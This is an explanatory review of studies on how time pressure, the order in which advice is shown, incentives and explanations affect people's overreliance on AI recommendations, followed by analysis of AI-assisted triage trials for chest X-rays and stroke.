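Score per minute can also be misleading when mistakes do serious harm. In the same 20 minutes, a person with advice-first earns 5.1 more points than a person with judgment-first, but also drops 2.4 more points through wrong and second-best choices. Judgment-first is better if each dropped point does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as an earned point does good. This assumes that leaving an alien untreated does no harm. In a real emergency department, patients can get worse while they wait, which favours the faster arrangement.

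Score per minute also rewards guessing. In a puzzle with five medicines, a random choice scores 0.3 on average, so someone who guessed every 10 seconds would earn 1.8 points per minute, more than any group in the experiment. Someone who copied the AI every 10 seconds would earn 4.2. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing arrangements that are all acceptably accurate.

### Hurried habits that persist

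The first experiment, with 159 participants, had less clear results. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. When people saw the advice first, overreliance rose only from 0.51 without the clocks to 0.56 with them, which was not statistically significant. People were faster when they saw the advice first than when they made their own judgment first, whether the clocks were on (39 seconds compared with 56) or off (48 compared with 65).

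People who had worked with the clocks kept working quickly after the clocks were gone. Participants started with or without the clocks at random, so this lingering speed could have affected about three-quarters of the shifts without clocks.

Comparing the two experiments shows the same thing. These are the average seconds per puzzle:

| | Clocks off, first experiment | No clocks, second experiment | Clocks on, first experiment | Clocks, second experiment |
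|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63 | 86 | 41 | 44 |
| Advice-first | 48 | 76 | 39 | 41 |
| Judgment-first | 65 | 79 | 56 | 55 |

People worked at nearly the same speed in both experiments when the clocks were on, but with the clocks off they were 14 to 28 seconds faster in the first experiment, where most of them had already worked under time pressure. The five-minute shifts may partly explain this, since a shift that short can feel urgent even without a clock for each puzzle.

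Swaroop and colleagues suspect that people learn to do the task quickly and keep doing it that way, even if they become less accurate. In the drone-style task described earlier, students also kept complying with an aid after the time pressure ended, but that aid was right 95% of the time. Continuing to comply is riskier with an AI that gives wrong or second-best advice on 40% of puzzles.

Time pressure also seems to change who overrelies. The researchers split participants in half by how much they overrelied. A person's half in the first shift predicted their half in the other three only when the first shift had clocks, although just 41 people had a first shift without clocks. If the result holds up, watching people use an AI without a deadline may not show who will overrely on it under one.

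### Heavy reliers and hard puzzles

Judgment-first may still be worth the extra time on hard puzzles for people who overrely more on AI advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure in the second experiment, these people scored 55% on hard puzzles with advice-first and 70% with judgment-first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same in both orders and were faster with advice-first. People who overrelied less did about as well in either order and were usually faster with advice-first.

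This pattern fits how the puzzles worked. On a hard puzzle, a person who checks only the recommended medicine can easily accept it even when it is only the second-best. Having to answer first makes them look at the alternatives before they see the recommendation.

The evidence is thin, however. The mixed group under time pressure had about 46 members, so perhaps 23 of them were heavy reliers. At 54 seconds a puzzle, each person completed about 22 puzzles, and fewer than four of these were hard puzzles that showed the advice first. The 55% is therefore based on roughly 85 answers. Selection may also exaggerate the difference. People were classed as heavy reliers because they had accepted bad advice, and some of those same answers may have lowered their advice-first score.

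The researchers partly avoided this problem in a separate test of complementarity. They grouped people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and measured accuracy in the second half. Under time pressure, people with low overreliance who received advice were more accurate than both the AI and the people without advice, whether the advice came before or after their own judgment. People with high overreliance were more accurate than the people without advice, but not reliably more accurate than the AI. None of the personality traits measured by questionnaire reliably predicted overreliance.

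### Less time to answer or less time to revise

The time limits in the alien task applied to the whole decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied decisions in which people gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They separately varied the time people had to work on the problem before that first answer and the time they had to weigh the suggestion before giving a final one. Participants did one task on spatial reasoning and one on estimating counts.

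Shortening the time before the first answer affected some tasks differently from others. Swaroop and colleagues, who discuss this experiment in their own paper, report that it did not consistently increase reliance on the AI. Shortening the time after the advice usually made people less likely to follow the AI. Participants tended to keep their initial answers.

Changing an answer takes more work than keeping it, because the person has to read the suggestion, compare it with their own answer and decide which is better. A short revision period therefore makes people less likely to benefit from good advice or be misled by bad advice. In the switching model, suppose that a shorter revision period cuts the switch rate on disagreements from 50% to 30% for someone who is right 60% of the time alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 75% to 69%. With an AI that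 is right half the time, it rises from 55% to 57%.

Time pressure can instead increase reliance on AI advice when the advice comes first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants predicted students' performance after seeing an AI's prediction. With more time, they were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. The paper suggests that anchoring explains both results, with hurried participants staying close to the AI's prediction here and to their own answers in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

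### X-ray images inspected for 4.5 or 9 seconds

Anchoring is harder to reconcile with the luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey, published online in 2020 and in print in 2022. In two experiments, people searched X-ray images alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. Each person had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in the first experiment, and after the inspection but before the final decision in the second.

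Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid in the experiment where the advice came before the inspection, but it harmed only the people working alone in the experiment where the advice came afterward. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, although Rice and colleagues had found that it could with a highly reliable aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

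If hurried people anchor on early advice, a highly reliable aid should have protected them in the first experiment. It didn't, possibly because the advice didn't shorten the search. In their later luggage study, Rieger and colleagues discuss a standard model of visual search in which people examine one item at a time and stop when they find the target. A warning about a whole bag doesn't show where the weapon is, so people who want to confirm it still have to search for about as long. The AI in the alien puzzles instead named one medicine and a symptom that supported it, which gave people something specific to check.

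Late advice may have helped in Rieger and Manzey's study because the time limit applied to inspecting the image, so people could use the advice to make up for a poor inspection. Late advice also helped in Hua and colleagues' face-matching study, which had the same kind of limit. Inspecting a bag also differs from committing to an answer, because someone who has only looked at the image has no answer to take back.

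The evidence that order matters in luggage screening comes from comparing two separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed. It also conflicts with the alien study, in which advice protected the score about equally well in either order.

### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which part of the decision each study shortened.

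| Order | What the limit shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | The whole decision | Overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 (Swaroop and colleagues) |
| Advice-first | Inspection of the image | The aid did not protect performance (Rieger and Manzey) |
| Advice after inspection | Inspection of the image | The aid protected performance (Rieger and Manzey) |
| Judgment-first | Time before the first answer | No consistent change in reliance (Cao and colleagues) |
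| Judgment-first | Time after the advice | Reliance usually fell (Cao and colleagues) |
| Judgment-first | Both periods | Overreliance rose from 0.36 to 0.44 (Swaroop and colleagues) |

When people answer before seeing the advice, having less time for that first answer usually makes it worse, which leaves more for the advice to correct. Having less time after the advice makes them less likely to correct their answer. The time limits in the alien task shortened both periods, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out, which would explain why overreliance rose so little. Some of the increase may not be reliance, since people in a hurry can also make the same mistakes as the AI on their own.

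So having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can work under a deadline if they have time left to revise. If they spend all their time on their own answer, they won't get much from the advice. If they don't have time for a useful first answer, showing the advice first is probably better, provided that the AI is clearly more accurate than the hurried person and its mistakes aren't too serious.

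### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes the most direct recent test of this idea, which used writing instead of choices between fixed answers. Participants had either sufficient or insufficient time, and they had access to a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) early, late, throughout or not at all.

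People who had access to the LLM from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when time was insufficient, but tended to write worse ones when time was sufficient. Extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone, but only modestly improved the other group's. This is consistent with early help replacing thinking that people would otherwise have had time to do.

However, the people who "began alone" included those who never got access to the LLM, so the comparison under insufficient time partly reflects having help at all rather than having it early. Comparing late access with no access tells us more about the effect of late help. With sufficient time, late access reduced myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own position, compared with no access, while the number of arguments was similar.

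Early advice also led to better results in a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. They averaged 631 seconds a case instead of 688, but the difference was not significant. Among clinicians who had followed the study's protocol, those who saw the AI's opinion first were 92 seconds faster, a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier clinical study in which the order made no difference to the time people spent. Cases in the diagnosis trial averaged more than ten minutes, so it shows little about decisions made in seconds.

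In an emergency, the people who design the system can't fully control whether advice comes before or after a doctor's own judgment, because doctors decide at different moments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows how this happens in an experiment where 35 clinicians listened to reports on 12 simulated trauma patients and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and a countdown then gave the clinicians 30 seconds to answer. For half the patients, the report ended with recommendations from a simulated AI, 75% of which were right.

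In 134 of 408 decisions (33%), the clinician had answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians who did see a recommendation rarely changed their minds. They corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right recommendation in 15 of 66 cases (23%), and abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31 cases (6%).

Clinicians were still more accurate with the recommendations and an on-screen summary of the patient's condition than with no AI support, but the recommendations may explain only part of this. Among final answers that clinicians chose before the end of the report, 64% were right with AI support and 56% without it. No recommendation had appeared when they chose these answers, but the 64% excludes wrong early answers that they later corrected.

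An AI that reads medical scans can often prepare its advice before the doctor opens the image. In a trauma room, an AI receives the patient's vital signs and examination results at the same time as the doctors or later, so it too faces a trade-off between speed and accuracy. An earlier recommendation would reach more clinicians in time to influence them, but the AI would have less information and might be less accurate.

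## Getting hurried people to check the advice that needs it

People who don't have time to check every AI recommendation can still check some. Most remedies for overreliance make people think longer, so under time pressure a remedy's value depends on how many errors it prevents and how much time it takes from other cases.

### What a check is worth

Checking a recommendation pays when

w × d × L > v × t

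Here w is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss from the error, t is the time the check takes, and v is the value of each unit of that time if spent elsewhere.

Suppose an AI sorts 100 invoices into genuine and fraudulent, and a clerk can check its verdicts. Each error costs $50, and a minute of the clerk's time is worth $5. Eighty invoices are easy and 20 are hard.

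| | Easy invoice | Hard invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is wrong | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that a check finds the error | 90% | 60% |
| Time for a check | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Value of a check | $0.90 | $9.00 |
| Cost of the time | $1.67 | $5.00 |

The clerk should check the hard invoices and accept the AI's verdict on the easy ones. Without any checks, 7.6 of the AI's errors get through on average. If the clerk has 20 minutes, checking every hard invoice prevents 3.6 of them. Dividing the 20 minutes equally gives each invoice 12 seconds. If the chance of finding an error grows in proportion to the time spent, equal checking prevents only 1.6 errors. The number may be even lower, because the first 12 seconds on a hard invoice may reveal nothing.

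More time pressure raises v. When v is $10 a minute, checking a hard invoice costs more than the $9 the check is worth, so a hurried person who checks less may be making the right choice. Hard cases are also not worth checking if the person can't recognise the error. A check that found only 10% of the errors on hard invoices would be worth $1.50, and the clerk would do better to accept the verdict or pass the invoice to someone else.

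Checks can also introduce errors. If the clerk wrongly overrules 2% of the correct verdicts they check, checking all 80 easy invoices removes 1.4 errors but adds 1.6. Checking the 20 hard invoices removes 3.6 errors and adds 0.3.

Nobody knows w for each case in advance. A forced pause applies to every case alike, while other remedies direct checking to where it is most useful, based on the AI's stated confidence or the person's record of accepting wrong advice.

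### Forced pauses

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" in medicine.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

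| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Forcing didn't raise overall accuracy. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so forcing probably led people to reject some good advice.

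The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that takes a second to click. Hurried people in the alien-medicine study took 41 seconds a puzzle when the advice came first, and a 30-second wait would use up most of that. Answering before seeing the advice also added time in that study.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but the rise from 3% to 6% among people low in it was not significant. Both groups did improve at finding the right ingredient to remove.

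*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. This is a particular concern for people already struggling to keep up.

### More time where the AI is unsure

A less time-consuming approach is to give people extra time only on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how to divide limited time this way. One of its examples is a company whose fraud system flags more invoices than its experts can examine closely.

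They model anchoring as giving the AI's advice too much weight. For a yes-or-no question,

odds of "yes" = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

With no bias, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring makes β greater than 1. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, the evidence favours "no" by 6 to 1, and an AI that is right 80% of the time says "yes". The advice favours "yes" by 4 to 1, so a person with no bias answers "no", by 6 to 4. If anchoring raises β to 1.5, the advice counts as 8 to 1, and the person answers "yes", by 8 to 6.

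After finding that extra time reduced anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence, and compared this policy with several other ways of allocating time. When people also saw information about the AI's confidence, the policy helped them reject wrong, low-confidence predictions, but overall performance was about the same under every policy.

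The lack of an overall gain isn't surprising, since time added to one case is taken from another. If the AI is unsure and wrong in 10% of cases, and extra time raises accuracy on those cases by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, minus any losses on the cases that got less time.

This approach also needs an AI whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes user studies with a calibrated AI, whose confidence matched how often it was right, and an overconfident AI. The calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%. With an overconfident AI, people would spend less time on some of the errors that most need checking.

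### Assistance adapted to the person

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues point out in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* that some forms of AI assistance save time but increase overreliance, while others do the opposite. They propose choosing the form of assistance to suit each question and each user.

The alien-medicine study supports this idea, since only people who relied heavily on the AI seemed to benefit from answering hard puzzles before seeing its advice. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate a person's overreliance rate as they work and adjust the assistance, because that rate stayed stable during the study.

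The estimate may take a long time to become reliable if the AI is usually right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 cases give about five chances to observe overreliance. If someone follows the wrong advice in three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of following wrong advice runs from about 15% to 95%. Estimating the rate also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which may mean adding test cases with known answers, and these take up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

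Adapting assistance to a person's behaviour may also change that behaviour. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reports an exploratory finding that people learn different strategies for using AI depending on the assistance they saw earlier. Someone who starts carefully may therefore become less careful once they get quick advice.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that learns by trial which kind of support works best for each person. The paper's simulations identify the patterns of expertise for which a personal policy beats a single policy for everyone. A personal policy adds little if everyone needs help with the same cases.

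AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a news release about work by Buçinca and Gajos, describes two experiments with support that adapted through reinforcement learning, meaning the system learned from the results of its choices. When the system was optimized for accuracy, people made significantly more accurate decisions than people whose support always gave them the answer. In many cases, they and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. This comparison does not show whether adaptive support is better than a well-chosen fixed arrangement, such as giving everyone advice only on request.

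### Explanations that people can verify

An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making the check quicker or errors easier to find. To do this, it has to give the person something to test, such as the intermediate symptom that the AI named in the alien puzzles. An explanation that would sound just as plausible for a wrong answer takes time to read without helping people find errors.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of AI predictions with 320 people, who judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not meaningfully change accuracy, but there was evidence that they led people to follow the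 AI's predictions more often, whether those were right or wrong.

The explanation appeared word by word, and the response clock started only after the last word. The recorded times therefore leave out the wait for the text, which could matter a great deal to someone in a hurry. Length may also affect how people use the advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research that links more elaborate explanations and harder tasks to stronger overreliance.

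A permanent reminder that the AI can be wrong takes little time to read. Marusich and colleagues describe a comparison by Bo and colleagues in which such reminders tended to improve how people relied on an LLM. Other interventions reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

### Loss penalties and a 30-second timer

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested explanations under higher stakes and time pressure. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered once, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

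- a $0.50 bonus for every correct answer
- the same bonus, with a $0.80 loss for every wrong answer
- a $0.50 bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

One group got no explanations, another saw the words that the AI associated with its verdict highlighted, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers measured how often people corrected a mistake after right advice and how often they kept a right answer after wrong advice. The table compares each kind of pressure with the ordinary bonus.

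| Explanation | Loss penalty | 30-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corrections little changed, fewer right answers kept | Corrections little changed, fewer right answers kept |
| Highlighted words | More corrections, right answers kept about as often | Fewer corrections, fewer right answers kept |
| Written by ChatGPT | Fewer corrections, fewer right answers kept | Fewer corrections, fewer right answers kept |

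Higher stakes therefore improved the use of advice in one condition and worsened it in the others. The improvement was limited, because highlighting had reduced corrections under the ordinary bonus, and the penalty didn't raise them above the level among people who saw no highlighting.

The written explanations improved both measures under the ordinary bonus, but the timer and the penalty cancelled that benefit. ChatGPT could have written an explanation for either verdict on the same review, so its text did little to help people tell a right verdict from a wrong one. Overall accuracy was still higher with the explanations than without them.

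With the loss penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Going by the value-of-checking calculation, this is probably because people can tell real hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, so looking longer finds few errors.

With the timer, people used only about 20 of their 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith conclude that people rushed and relied more on the AI. But the groups with explanations also corrected fewer of their mistakes when the AI was right, which suggests that they became worse at using advice, not just more willing to follow it. The evidence that people kept fewer of their right answers is clearer, because the statistical models found no clear effect of time pressure on corrections.

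### Paying people to solve cases themselves

Shaw and Nave found that paying for correct answers and giving feedback made people reject more wrong advice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, instead paid people extra for solving cases on their own. Their model starts from the fact that accepting advice takes almost no effort. If γ is the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort, a person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the advice when

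AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence and a wrong one costs nothing. Someone who would be right 80% of the time gains only 0.6 pence on average by solving a case instead of accepting advice that is right 70% of the time. If they would give up a penny to avoid the effort, they will accept the advice. A bonus of 1.25 pence for each right answer reached alone would make up for the effort, because they would earn it 80% of the time, which averages a penny per case.

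The researchers call this a misalignment of incentives. But accepting less accurate advice can be the right choice if the time saved does more good on another case, as with the invoices. It becomes a problem for an organisation when errors harm it more than they harm the person making the decision.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had classified the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI had low confidence. People earned the bonus even when their answer matched the AI's.

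| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The last row is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the average number of images completed by average accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by a point but slowed people down, so they gave about 0.9 fewer right answers and 0.9 fewer wrong ones than the group without a bonus. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load.

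The accuracy gains are less certain than the paper suggests. With 60 people in each group, the overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations gives a t statistic of about 0.5, far from significant, but the paper reports 5.04. The weighting seems to have made the test count thousands of independent participants. On images where people usually beat the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, but this would not be significant with 60 people per group either. The fall in outright acceptance is large enough that it is still convincing.

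Some of that fall was superficial. People who could earn a bonus on every image often chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway (45%, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus). Some will have reached the same answer honestly, but others said they had already agreed with the AI and wanted the extra payment.

### Saying "I don't know"

When a check is unlikely to find an error, a person may do better to decline to answer or pass the case on. Access to AI can make people less willing to do this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, chosen because their AI almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

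| Share of questions people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a: people could ask a live AI | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b: people could see a recorded AI answer | 44% | 3% |
| Study 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3: money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4: advice appeared automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4: advice appeared automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

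In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the studies without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it.

In Studies 2 to 4, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People asked for advice less often in the two studies where they had a choice, and people with AI gave more right answers. In Study 3, however, people with AI still answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

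Participants rarely declined to answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But participants who had found AI reliable on other questions had some reason to trust it. The experiments don't show whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right, when answering would often be the better choice.

The experiments also did not test time pressure. A deadline might make people decline more often because declining is quick, or less often because copying the AI's answer is just as quick.

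### Which remedies have faced a deadline

An experiment that tests a remedy under only one deadline can't show how the deadline changes the remedy's effect. It would have to test the remedy with both more and less time.

| Remedy | Time limit | Compared more and less time? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | None | No |
| Extra time for low-confidence cases (Rastogi and colleagues) | Limited time shared among cases | Yes, for the effect of time on anchoring |
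| Narrative explanations (Marusich and colleagues) | None | No |
| Highlighted or written explanations (Haduong and Smith) | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | Yes |
| Loss penalty (Haduong and Smith) | None | No |
| Bonus for solving alone (Holstein and colleagues) | Five minutes for 30 images | No |
| Money at stake when people can decline (Marcoccia and colleagues) | None | No |

The forcing design that has been tested directly under time pressure, in the alien-medicine study, requires people to answer before they see the advice. The study did not adapt whether the answer or the advice came first to each person.

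Haduong and Smith did not test the loss penalty and the timer together, although many jobs involve both serious consequences and little time. The penalty made people slower and the timer made them faster, so the effect of one alone doesn't reliably predict what people would do under both.

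## Speed and patient outcomes in time-critical medicine

The experiments so far counted right and wrong answers. A patient gains from a right answer only if treatment follows, and from a faster one only if treatment starts sooner. Hospitals use AI to save time in three ways:

- It can reorder a queue, so that staff read the scans most likely to show something serious first.
- It can alert staff to an emergency that they may not have noticed yet.
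- It can advise on the diagnosis or treatment itself, as in most of the laboratory experiments.

Reordering and alerts mainly change when someone looks at a case, while advice on the diagnosis changes what they conclude.

### From minutes saved to a better outcome

An alert helps a patient only if the software detects the problem, someone sees the alert and agrees with it, a treatment team is available, treatment starts earlier, and the earlier start improves the patient's health.

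Suppose a radiologist takes 20 minutes to get to a scan, and the treatment team then needs 60 minutes to prepare. Software that cuts that wait to 5 minutes brings treatment forward from minute 80 to minute 65. But if the team is busy with another patient until minute 30, treatment starts at minute 90 with or without the software.

False alarms also take up time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emergency patients have a dangerous infection. An alert that catches 80% of them and wrongly goes off for 5% of the others produces 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff spend about four hours on the false ones, and they may start to ignore the true ones.

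### Two emergencies in one queue

Reordering a queue of scans doesn't give the radiologist more time, so moving one patient forward delays others. Suppose eight scans are waiting and each takes 10 minutes to read. Ana's scan is eighth and shows a blocked artery, which the AI detects. Ben's is second and shows a bleed, which the AI misses. The AI also wrongly flags the fifth and sixth scans. All three flagged scans move to the front in their order of arrival.

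| Minutes until the radiologist has read the scan | Order of arrival | AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 |
| Average of all eight patients | 45 | 45 |

Under the new order, Ana waits 50 minutes less and Ben waits 30 minutes more. If each minute of waiting harms Ben twice as much as it harms Ana, the new order is worse overall. Without the two false alarms, Ana would have waited 10 minutes and Ben 30, so most of Ben's added wait comes from false alarms on other people's scans.

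The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose a long queue takes time T to clear, the AI flags a share f of all scans, and it catches a share S of the emergencies. If emergencies are spread evenly through the queue, their average wait is T/2 without reordering. With it, flagged scans wait fT/2 on average and the rest wait (1 + f)T/2, which gives

average time saved per emergency = (S − f) × T/2

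If an AI catches 90% of the emergencies in an eight-hour queue and flags 20% of the scans, emergencies wait 2.8 hours less on average, but those it misses wait 0.8 hours longer than they would without the AI. If it flags 60%, the average reduction falls to 1.2 hours and missed emergencies wait 2.4 hours longer.

### Chest X-rays in England

In the LungIMPACT trial, using AI to reorder the queue of chest X-rays led to faster reports but not faster diagnoses. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that primary care had requested from five National Health Service trusts. They randomly assigned each day to AI reordering or the usual queue. On reordering days, the AI immediately notified staff of any X-ray it found abnormal. Those writing the reports could see the AI's findings every day, so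 the trial tested only the effect of reordering. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, describes it as the largest randomised trial of its kind.

| Median time from X-ray | Usual queue | AI reordering |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
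| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage of cancer at diagnosis didn't differ reliably either. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, so the median wait for a scan is longer than the wait for a diagnosis. Among scans within 14 days of the X-ray, the median wait was 8 days in both groups.

The 13 hours saved were small compared with the delays that followed. In April 2025, English patients were waiting a median of 15 days for a chest CT, although the national standard is 72 hours after an abnormal X-ray. In an earlier, much smaller study, some of the same researchers had radiographers report X-rays immediately and send patients for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but that study included only 49 cancers.

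Woznitza and colleagues' estimate of how reordering affected the time to diagnosis is too imprecise to support their claim that the trial conclusively showed no effect. The confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. The trial was large enough to detect a ten-day improvement, but not a saving of 13 hours. The evidence on CT scans is stronger, with an interval from 7% faster to 2% slower.

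Even the 13-hour estimate may overstate how much time reordering saves. Both groups of X-rays came from the same hospitals, and many X-rays waited more than a day for a report. Flagged X-rays from a day with reordering could therefore be reported before X-rays from the ordinary day before, making the ordinary group wait longer than it would in a hospital without the AI.

### Stroke alerts in four Houston hospitals

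Stroke alerts save minutes in treating a large vessel occlusion, in which a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter, usually inserted at the groin, but this procedure, called thrombectomy, works less well the longer it is delayed.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that looks for large-vessel blockages on CT scans and alerts the stroke team's phones, on average within five minutes of the scan. Four hospitals switched it on one at a time, six weeks apart, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, helps separate the software's effect from gradual improvements that would have happened anyway, which matters because hospitals constantly try to shorten treatment times.

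| 243 patients who had a thrombectomy | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to start of procedure | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Median time from arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

Alerts brought the procedure forward by 11.2 minutes (confidence interval about 4 to 18) after adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity. The time to the drug didn't change significantly. Treatment times showed no trend within the periods before or after the alerts were introduced, so gradual improvement is an unlikely explanation.

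The alerts came in an app that also let the whole team view the scan and message each other, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the time saved came from detection and how much from better communication. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that staff may have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alert.

The trial was too small to show whether the time saved reduced disability. The odds ratio for independence after 90 days was 1.3, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 4.0, which is consistent with both serious harm and a large benefit. Patients typically arrived more than two hours after someone had last seen them well, so the 11 minutes saved were only about 5% of the total delay.

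The fall in deaths is hard to credit to speed. A drop of 19 percentage points is very large for 11 minutes saved, and the researchers say the explanation isn't clear. Patients treated after the alerts began had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, though neither difference was significant. The comparison of deaths also didn't adjust for which hospital treated the patient.

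Alerts may save more time for patients who first reach a hospital that can't do the procedure, a group that the Houston trial excluded. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues in which transfers from such hospitals became 37 minutes shorter after the same software was introduced, and the procedure started 15 minutes sooner at the main hospital. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, in 222 patients at one hospital. Both studies compared patients before and after the software was introduced, so other improvements over the same years could explain the faster times. One of Akhter's co-authors also worked for the software's maker.

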